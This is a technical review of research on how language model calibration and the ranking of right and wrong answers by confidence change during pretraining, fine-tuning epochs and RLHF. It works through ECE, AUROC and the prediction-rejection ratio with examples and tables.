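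*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar fall in ECE on test data during pretraining, but in a much simpler setting where models learned text generated by artificial grammars.

The contrary result comes from Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*. Durai trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. The measure of confidence was the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

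$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \ln V - H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, so the divergence grows as the model becomes more certain. Durai divided each run into phases and compared their averages:

| Phase | Steps | KL divergence from uniform | ECE on WikiText-2 | ECE on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50–1,500 | 9.471 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| Middle | 1,550–2,900 | 9.523 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
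| Late | 2,950–3,000 | 9.529 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

Between the early and middle phases, confidence rose and calibration got worse in all five runs. Calibration worsened more on AG News, a set of news articles that the models did not train on. Both changes are small in absolute terms, about 0.1 percentage points on WikiText-2 and 0.7 on AG News.

The design also limits what the result shows. Durai set the phase boundaries from the confidence curve itself, so some difference in confidence between phases was guaranteed, although the rise in ECE was not. The late phase covers only the last 50 steps, too few to tell whether calibration would have recovered. The paper gives no loss figures, so readers can't check whether calibration worsened while the held-out loss was still falling, which would count against the theory, or only after it began to rise.

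### Confidence in whole answers on Olmo 3

A model that predicts the next token well may still fail to signal when its answer is wrong. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence in answers on a much larger scale, using checkpoints from two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Marin. Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 51.9% at 10% of its pretraining (0.59 trillion tokens) to 65.6% at the end (5.93 trillion tokens).

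Base models are bad at stating their confidence, so the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 trivia questions to rate answers from 0 to 9. The confidence score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. When the adapter was trained and tested on the same checkpoint, its AUROC was 0.860 at 10% of pretraining and 0.885 at 100%.

With nearly 5,000 test questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.005, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gain. Variation between training seeds for the adapter might explain it, because this comparison used only one seed. The result shows no sign that ranking declined during pretraining, even though the composition effect could have lowered AUROC as accuracy rose.

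An adapter, however, needs labeled answers, as a probe does, so its score doesn't measure what the model signals without help. Wang and colleagues also measured agreement among the model's own answers, which needs no training, and found an AUROC of 0.884 on the same questions. But they pooled the checkpoints from 40% of pretraining onward, so that figure can't show a trend over pretraining.

The GPT-2 and Olmo results may point in different directions partly because the studies measured different things. Durai measured the calibration of next-token predictions, while Wang and colleagues' adapter results concern how well confidence ranks whole answers. Calibration can worsen while ranking improves, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also measured next-token ECE and found that it stayed low.

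Small size alone is not a convincing explanation either, because ECE fell in the models trained on artificial grammars. Repeated data is a more plausible explanation. WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so 3,000 steps probably took GPT-2 through it several times, while a run like Olmo 3's draws on trillions of tokens. Durai doesn't state the number of passes, or whether the models started from random weights or from the released GPT-2. If they started from the released weights, the experiment was fine-tuning. Training the same small model for the same number of steps, once on fresh text and once on repeated text, would take little compute and show whether repetition is the cause.

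### Does confidence follow what the model knows?

AUROC can stay steady even when a confidence score doesn't reflect what a particular checkpoint knows. Some questions are easy at every checkpoint and others are hard at every checkpoint, so a score can rank answers well by tracking question difficulty alone. To test for this, Wang and colleagues took the confidence scores from one checkpoint and reused them unchanged for later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. Although the copied scores contained no information about the later checkpoints, they had an AUROC of 0.832 on Olmo 3 7B.

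To include the questions that a test on unchanged grades leaves out, they use a knowledge contrast set, which contains only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B learned to answer 527 of the 4,960 trivia questions and began getting 226 others wrong, which gives a contrast set of 753 questions.

Each question in the set comes with two answers, exactly one of which is right. If the checkpoints gave them confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the first is the right one is

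$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}$$

This treats the two answers as independent. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14, and two equal confidences always become 0.5 and 0.5. A score that depends only on the question therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 on the contrast set, even if its AUROC on all questions is high.

For Olmo 3 7B on trivia questions, with results averaged over the later checkpoints:

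| Confidence score | AUROC on all questions | AUROC on contrast sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores copied from an earlier checkpoint | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Always trusting the later checkpoint more | 0.530 | 0.627 |
| Agreement among the checkpoint's own answers | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Adapter trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Adapter trained on the checkpoints tested | 0.890 | 0.795 |

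The last three scores are almost equal on all questions but clearly different on the contrast sets. Agreement responds only partly to changes in knowledge. When Wang and colleagues weighted learned and lost questions equally, it favored the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results for adapters trained on earlier checkpoints were less dependable. On the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, such an adapter had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.688, lower than the 0.712 from simply trusting the later checkpoint more. Training an adapter on the tested checkpoints helped on the kinds of questions used in training, but that advantage largely disappeared on biomedical questions.

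A developer who wants to use one adapter or probe throughout pretraining faces another problem, because the direction of transfer matters:

| Adapter trained at | AUROC at 10% of pretraining | AUROC at 100% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% | 0.671 | 0.885 |

An adapter trained on the early checkpoint still works on the final one, but an adapter trained on the final checkpoint works badly on the early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while a late adapter may rely on features that did not exist at the early checkpoint. Their support for this is indirect. They trained ten adapters per checkpoint with different seeds and found that the adapters' internal states tended to vary more at later checkpoints, as if more features were available.

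This asymmetry can mislead researchers who study training after the fact. If they fit a probe to the finished model and run it on old checkpoints, the error signal would appear to improve from 0.671 to 0.885. With a new adapter at each checkpoint, it improves only from 0.860 to 0.885, so most of the apparent gain would come from the probe fitting the early model poorly.

### When truth becomes readable from activations

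To find when a linear probe can first distinguish true statements from false ones, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted new probes to every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model at 360 pretraining checkpoints. One test used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probe accuracy rose early and then fluctuated for the rest of the run, with the best results in the middle layers. The information therefore appears early and doesn't seem to fade. But people wrote these answers, so the test doesn't show whether a probe could catch the model's own mistakes equally well.

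In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a model trained only to predict text can come to represent truth because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, they found that two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false claims were spread at random. A model can therefore predict the next claim better if it represents whether earlier claims were false.

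They built a small artificial language to test this idea. Each sequence has a subject and its attribute, followed by a second subject and its attribute, such as a capital city and then a nationality. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. Recognizing that the first fact is false tells the model not to bet on the correct attribute for the second. With many possible attributes, the saving in loss approaches

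$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 when half the sequences are true and only 0.056 when 99% are, as in their main experiment.

Even that small saving was enough, but it took time to have an effect. A one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. A model stopped at that point would give nearly 100% probability to the memorized attribute whether the sequence was true or false. A linear classifier suddenly became able to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the model's confidence on false sequences fell at about the same time.

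Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of events in small transformers trained on simple English facts. They present the artificial model as a proof of concept and don't claim that large models work the same way. Llama 3 8B does fit the idea in one respect, since its probability for a correct fact was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

### Uncertainty in long texts

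Most of these results concern single tokens or short answers. Over longer passages, base models have a calibration problem that more scale improves only slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on text that people wrote. A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\,\ln \hat p(y \mid x) \;=\; -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\,\ln \hat p(y \mid x)$$

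The left side averages over text that the model generates, and the right side over human text $p^*$.

In base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the left side was too large, and the gap grew as the text got longer. During training, the model always predicts the next token from human text. When it writes, it has to continue from its own output, including any odd token it has just picked, and its uncertainty builds up. This doesn't contradict the argument for calibration, which concerns predictions about text or questions like those in training.

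Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model in which a generation goes off course whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of picking such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and extra data barely helps, because more text always brings more rare words. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33.

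Their measurements roughly agree. The fitted exponents for text were about 0 in older model families and −0.13 in newer ones, and those for code were about −0.2 and −0.35. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The measurements compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, so applying these figures to a longer training run is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, longer pretraining won't fix this kind of miscalibration, but there is no sign that it makes the problem worse.

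### Overtraining before fine-tuning

A longer run could also do damage that appears only after the next stage of training, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, and gave each the same kind of instruction tuning. The base model improved throughout pretraining. After tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on a set of science questions.

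The public checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on budgets of 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average cross-entropy loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Past a certain point, this sensitivity outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

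These experiments measured task scores and perplexity, not confidence. A rise in perplexity could mean that the model has lost knowledge, that its probabilities have become miscalibrated, or both. No one seems to have published a test of whether overtraining also weakens the error signal after fine-tuning. A straightforward test would be to fine-tune an earlier and a later checkpoint with the same data and settings, then compare how much ECE and AUROC change.

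The Olmo 3 results can't fill this gap, because Wang and colleagues tested the checkpoints without instruction tuning. Olmo 3 7B also trained on only about 850 tokens per parameter, below the roughly 2,500 beyond which the damage appeared in OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues did not find the damage in OLMo-7B, which had reached only about 430.

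## Testing the effect of fine-tuning epochs

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer often trains for several passes over a few thousand examples, so the loss on held-out data can start to rise. Past that point, the theory that explains calibration in pretraining no longer gives a reason to expect the model to be calibrated. Researchers described the resulting damage in image classifiers years before they looked for it in language models. For both kinds of model, most of the evidence of damage is a rise in expected calibration error (ECE), and the few studies that measured ranking got quite different results.

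### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its held-out loss and its error rate both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell. The loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

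Once the network gets nearly all the training examples right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. The loss on an example falls from 0.105 when the right answer has a probability of 90% to 0.010 at 99%, and it never quite reaches zero. This extra confidence is rarely misplaced on the training set, where almost all the answers are right, but it carries over to new examples, where some answers are wrong.

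Take questions with two options, and let the logit of the model's preferred option exceed the other by a certain gap:

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss if the answer is right | Loss if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Once the gap is 1, widening it further can lower the loss on a right answer by at most 0.313, while the loss on a wrong answer grows almost as fast as the gap. Suppose that 71% of held-out answers are right when the gap is 1, and that after more training 73% are right and the gap is 2. The average loss rises from 0.603 to 0.667 and ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.15, even though the model answers more questions correctly.

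Under this mechanism, confidence should rise, but the ranking of answers by confidence need not get worse. If training doubled every gap, for example, the answers would stay in the same order and AUROC wouldn't change. Real training won't stretch all the gaps equally, so only measurement can show whether the order changes.

In language models, too, loss can get worse while task performance does not. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, with separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. In every combination of model, task and training method, held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and kept rising up to eight epochs. On the harder tasks, it rose by 40% to 120%. An automatic judge's score for the trained task held steady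 or improved over the same epochs.

Even when the training set was increased to 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher loss than the best one- or two-epoch run in all 12 comparisons. The models also became worse at following general instructions with longer training. On one task, the fully fine-tuned Qwen3 model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

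O'Neill and colleagues did not measure calibration. A rise in loss this large makes miscalibration likely, but some of the rise may have another cause. In text generation, the loss is computed over every token of one reference answer, so it also rises when a model comes to prefer a different but equally good wording.

### Three epochs of instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs and measured its calibration after each one. They trained on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. They used the same three tests as in their pretraining experiment.

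When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights, more epochs made ECE worse in almost every case, while accuracy stayed roughly level. Calibration suffered most with training on Alpaca. After one epoch, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA on the multiple-choice test MMLU, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its ECE then rose quickly. The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity, since Alpaca's responses cluster around similar content. This is a guess based on a plot of the responses. The datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and no experiment varied diversity alone.

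LoRA gave a much milder result. What it adds to each weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 over the epochs. This could mean that LoRA keeps the model from overfitting a small dataset. But the researchers took the full fine-tuning settings from one public project and the LoRA settings from another, so any difference between the two methods may be due as much to the settings as to the methods themselves.

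Later results weaken the case for LoRA as a safeguard. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that fine-tuned models often become overconfident, especially on small datasets, and tries to correct this in models trained with LoRA. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text. LoRA had the lower ECE on two of the tasks and full fine-tuning on two others. O'Neill and colleagues found that held-out loss rose after two epochs under LoRA as well. They had tuned the learning rate for each method, and the best rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A LoRA run at a lower rate might drift little only because it has hardly fitted the data.

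More recently, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the ECE of Llama 3 8B rose from 2.82% to 6.33% between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, while accuracy improved by only 0.4 points. None of these results shows whether wrong answers became harder to identify.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

The fullest test of ranking is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026). It covers six models, from the small BART Base and Flan-T5 Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The paper computes twelve confidence scores for each model's outputs. Some use token probabilities, and others use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Several runs on the same input then give different outputs, and how well they agree can serve as a score.

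A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so ECE and AUROC don't apply directly. The paper uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. Reject outputs one at a time, least confident first, and after each rejection take the average quality of those that remain. Plotting this average against the share rejected gives a curve, and PRR compares the area under it with two others:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{conf}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

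$A_{\mathrm{random}}$ comes from rejecting outputs at random, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ comes from always rejecting the worst remaining output. A PRR of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means the model tends to be more confident in its worse outputs.

Suppose four translations have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and we reject the least confident one at a time. If confidence ranks them perfectly, the average quality with four, three, two and one remaining is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean of these is 0.75, compared with an expected 0.6 for random rejection. If the ranking swaps the two worst translations, the mean is 0.733 and PRR is 0.89. If it swaps the two best, the mean is 0.70 and PRR is 0.67, so ranking mistakes among the most confident outputs lower PRR more.

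The paper calls this measure calibration, but it is a measure of separability. Raising every confidence by the same amount leaves PRR unchanged. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, there is even an exact link to AUROC. If the curve counts the remaining errors as a share of all answers, as AUGRC does, then

$$\mathrm{PRR} = 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$$

so an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a PRR of 0.5. The version in the paper averages over the remaining outputs only, which gives the top of the ranking its extra weight and breaks the exact equality.

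### Twelve scores before and after fine-tuning

Six models, three tasks and twelve scores make 216 combinations. From the start of fine-tuning to the end, PRR fell in 112 of them and rose in 104. After correction for multiple comparisons, 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant. From the end of the first epoch to the end of training, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of those falls were significant.

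The paper concludes that fine-tuning moves these scores in an unpredictable direction. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because several of the scores, including entropy, rise as confidence falls. The paper did not reverse the sign of entropy before computing PRR. For BART on translation, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.209 and the PRR of average token entropy fell by 0.208. Both changes mean that ranking improved, but the tally records one improvement and one decline. Such a tally would tend to split almost evenly whether ranking had improved or worsened.

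It is safer to follow a single score whose direction is clear. For average token probability, PRR changed as follows between the first epoch and the last:

| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.131 | +0.010 | +0.016 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.161 | +0.131 | +0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.111 | −0.115 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.147 | +0.157 | +0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.019 | −0.007 | +0.078 |
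| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.023 | −0.005 | +0.007 |

PRR rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Each change is an average over three training runs, and eight of the 18 changes are smaller than the standard deviation between those runs. Nine of the other ten are rises. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, where PRR fell by 0.115, only just more than the standard deviation of 0.107.

The comparison with the untuned model is less useful. By the same score, PRR rose in 13 of 18 cases, and four of the five falls were on GSM8K. But for each untuned model, the paper lists the same GSM8K value for every score, apart from its sign, with no variation between runs. The untuned models probably got no answers right in the required format. If so, there was nothing to rank, and those four falls are uninformative. The paper also warns that confidence may not be meaningful before a model has learned the task.

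These runs also stopped early, once results on 100 validation examples had failed to improve for two epochs, so they show what happens in a normal run but reveal little about a long one. In a separate experiment the models trained for ten epochs, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that a single further epoch could lower PRR by as much as 0.290. That figure is the worst case across all the scores, including the backward ones, for which a lower PRR can be an improvement. For average token probability, the largest fall from one epoch to the next was 0.200, for Gemma 2 2B on SQuAD. Some of this is surely noise, since picking the largest drop from a jagged curve exaggerates the effect. It is still a good reason not to choose a confidence score at one epoch and release the model from another. On translation with Qwen 2.5 14B, a score based on the ratio between candidate outputs' probabilities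 did well in the first epochs, and one based on their sum did better later.

### Higher confidence with and without worse ranking

The same paper compares individual outputs from the first and last epochs. It calls an output relatively overconfident if its confidence rose while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. When confidence was measured by token probability, relative overconfidence was more common than relative underconfidence in five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of outputs became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. Average token probability generally rose from epoch to epoch for most outputs, whether or not they had improved, as one would expect from Guo and colleagues' work.

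Llama on SQuAD is also the only case with a sizable fall in PRR, so the drift and the loss of ranking occurred together there. But drift can occur without a loss of ranking. Flan-T5 drifted the other way on translation, where 80% of its outputs became relatively underconfident, and its PRR rose by 0.161.

Scores based on sampling tended to become underconfident. When the score was the variation between dropout outputs, 54% of BART's translations became relatively underconfident and 6% relatively overconfident. This finding is less certain because more variation means less confidence, so the score's sign must be reversed to measure confidence, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it was reversed. The finding also comes mostly from the two smallest models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, confidence and quality moved in the same direction for at least 92% of outputs.

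Training could change the order of two outputs whose quality hasn't changed if, as *Confident in a Confidence Score* suggests, a model becomes more confident in whatever resembles its training data. For BART, token probability ranked outputs partly by their similarity to the training set, but the association was modest and did not grow steadily. Measured on the same scale as PRR, it went from 0.208 after the first epoch to 0.160 after the tenth on SQuAD, and from 0.121 to 0.188 on GSM8K, with a peak of 0.323 in between. Similarity to the training data can therefore distort the ranking, but it remains unclear whether repeated passes make the distortion worse, through memorization or otherwise.

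### AUROC before and after fine-tuning

Two other studies from 2026 measured AUROC directly on factual questions, and both found that fine-tuning mostly helped. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters for one epoch, using LoRA and two of its variants. On trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B changed as follows:

| Confidence score | AUROC before | AUROC after, across the three methods |
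|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.815 | 0.866–0.888 |
| Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.815 | 0.853–0.869 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.846 | 0.820–0.830 |

Scores based on answer probability and on agreement improved for all three models on all three question sets, by up to 14 points on average across the methods. Token entropy and probes on the models' activations gave mixed results. Accuracy rose by only a few points, so the composition effect probably mattered little. Full fine-tuning produced the same broad pattern in all nine combinations of model and question set, which is evidence against the idea that only LoRA is safe.

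The gain may come more from format than from knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that agreement scores improved most where the tuned model's answers had become more uniform in length. It is easier to tell whether ten answers agree when they have the same format. Prompting the original models with short example answers did not make their answers uniform or improve AUROC, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

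If the benefit comes from learning a format, the model may get all of it in the first epoch, and a before-and-after comparison could hide a later decline. A longer run is therefore more informative. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA for four epochs, on up to 10,000 examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, which was only the control condition, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose in eight of nine cases, by as much as 0.071, and fell by 0.003 in the ninth. Any damage in the later epochs was too small to cancel the early gain. The paper gives no margins of error, and six of the nine changes are 0.015 or less, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their sizes.

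*Confident in a Confidence Score* also fine-tuned its models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with less favorable results. It reports that AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases, a count with the same sign problem as before. By token probability alone, AUROC rose for four models and fell for two, from 0.687 to 0.553 for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 0.532 to 0.465 for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used only part of the dataset's 817 questions, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance. If the drops are real, they may depend on the subject of the questions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text can have high confidence in it, and a few epochs on similar questions may raise that confidence further.

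### What the rise in ECE implies

The evidence that extra epochs do harm and the evidence that fine-tuning helps mostly concern different measures, so both can be right. Zhu and colleagues found that ECE rose with each epoch of full fine-tuning. A developer who relies on the model's probabilities being accurate, for instance by accepting every answer above 90%, would let through more errors than expected. The model's confidence could still rank correct answers above wrong ones as well as before. There is little evidence so far that more epochs erode this separability in runs of ordinary length, and the main evidence that they can comes from Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD.

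The evidence on long runs is less complete. O'Neill and colleagues trained for up to eight epochs but measured no confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* includes ten-epoch runs with confidence scores, but it reports their worst single steps and a few curves, not how many models ended up worse at ranking their outputs. Neither this paper nor the two AUROC studies separated questions whose grade had changed from those whose grade had stayed the same.

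A better test would use the design of O'Neill and colleagues, with separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs, and also measure ECE and AUROC for both token probability and agreement among samples. It should report AUROC separately for the questions whose grade did not change after the first epoch. To find out whether LoRA itself protects calibration, it should also compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal training loss, because otherwise the method that has fitted the data less will look safer.

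## Testing the effect of training on human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, which favors calibration on new examples until the model overfits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces that loss with an objective whose exact solution predicts overconfidence. The solution also shows when the overconfidence is easy to repair and when RLHF could make the model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Published measurements mostly show the predicted overconfidence, but few test ranking, and most compare models only before and after RLHF.

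### Why RLHF sharpens answers

RLHF maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To find the best possible model, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

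The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. RLHF therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the highest-rewarded answers among those the starting model could already give.

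Suppose the starting model gives "C" 60% and "D" 40%, the reward for "C" is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. RLHF raises the odds of "C" over "D" from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 = 11.1$, so the model now gives "C" 92% and "D" 8%. It still prefers the same answer, but if "C" is right on 60% of such questions, the model was calibrated before RLHF and is now overconfident by 32 points.

Developers fit the reward model so that a reward gap of 1 between two answers means about 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. With $\beta = 1$, a model that started with no preference between the two would choose that answer 73% of the time after training, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would choose it 88% of the time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of overshoot preference collapse and argues that it carries over to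 multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

The optimum doesn't depend on the number of training steps. With a fixed reward model, starting model and $\beta$, a longer run should move confidence in "C" toward 92% and then level off. Without the KL penalty, it would keep moving toward 100%. A second round of RLHF that starts from the finished model and uses the same reward would raise the limit to 99%, because it multiplies the odds by $e^2$ again.

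Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a stronger claim about proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. They argue that repeated updates push the model toward near-certainty in an answer even when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. But they analyze a version of PPO with clipping and no KL penalty. Clipping limits each update but not the total change, so their argument doesn't show that a run with the penalty would go that far.

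### When one temperature can undo the change

For two answers, the effect is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With $\ell$ for the log-odds and $\Delta r$ for the reward gap,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{new}} = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If the reward gap is proportional to the original log-odds, so that $\Delta r = k\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $k$ positive, then $\ell_{\mathrm{new}} = (1 + k/\beta)\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$. RLHF then multiplies every log-odds by the same factor, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A developer can estimate this factor from held-out questions and restore the original confidence by using it as the temperature that divides the logits.

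Other reward gaps are harder to undo. Take 50 questions on which the starting model is 60% confident and 50 on which it is 80% confident, and suppose it is calibrated on both. Its AUROC is 0.62. If RLHF changes none of the preferred answers and $\beta$ is 0.5, the outcome depends on the reward gaps:

| Reward gap on the 60% questions | Reward gap on the 80% questions | Confidence after RLHF | AUROC | Effect of one temperature |
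|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 92% and over 99.9% | 0.62 | Restores both groups |
| 1 | 1 | 92% and 97% | 0.62 | Can correct either group but not both |
| 1 | 0.25 | 92% and 87% | 0.38 | Can't restore the order |

In the last row, the reward model favors the preferred answer more strongly on the harder questions, perhaps because of the answer's style. This makes the language model more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often. Real RLHF can also change which answer the language model prefers. If the reward model is good at recognizing right answers, accuracy will rise, which will reduce some of the overconfidence.

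### Three early results on calibration

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy for the options in a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, before and after post-training. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, and the final model was much less so. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, because the base model averaged 73.7% on a separate set of multiple-choice exams and the final model averaged 74.0%. But post-training included supervised examples as well as RLHF, so the plots don't show how much of the loss of calibration came from RLHF.

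In what they called a quick experiment a year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had tested an RLHF model. Its calibration also looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. If that correction were exact, RLHF would have made the log-odds 2.5 times too large, turning a confidence of 60% into 73% and one of 80% into 97%. The result suggests that the reward gaps were roughly proportional to the original log-odds, possibly because developers often build the reward model from a copy of the language model, so the two may favor the same answers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't correct.

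Zhu and colleagues then found that RLHF did no significant further harm to calibration. They took the LLaMA-7B model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca for three epochs and trained it with PPO for three more. Expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise noticeably above the fine-tuned model's level and did not get worse from one RLHF epoch to the next.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. OpenAI compared a base model with a finished one, so its plots include any damage from fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues started from a model after fine-tuning had already damaged its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues showed that an RLHF model's confidence could be far too high but still easy to correct. None of the three reported whether RLHF changed AUROC.

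The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is also the most direct evidence here on longer RLHF, because it measured calibration after each epoch. It was a mild test, however. They used LoRA, which had changed calibration very little in their fine-tuning runs too, and the preference data came from GPT-4's rankings instead of people's. The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how far RLHF moved the model, and the KL divergence from the starting model is a better one. A developer who recorded this divergence, ECE and AUROC at each checkpoint, for several values of $\beta$, could test whether confidence levels off as the theory predicts.

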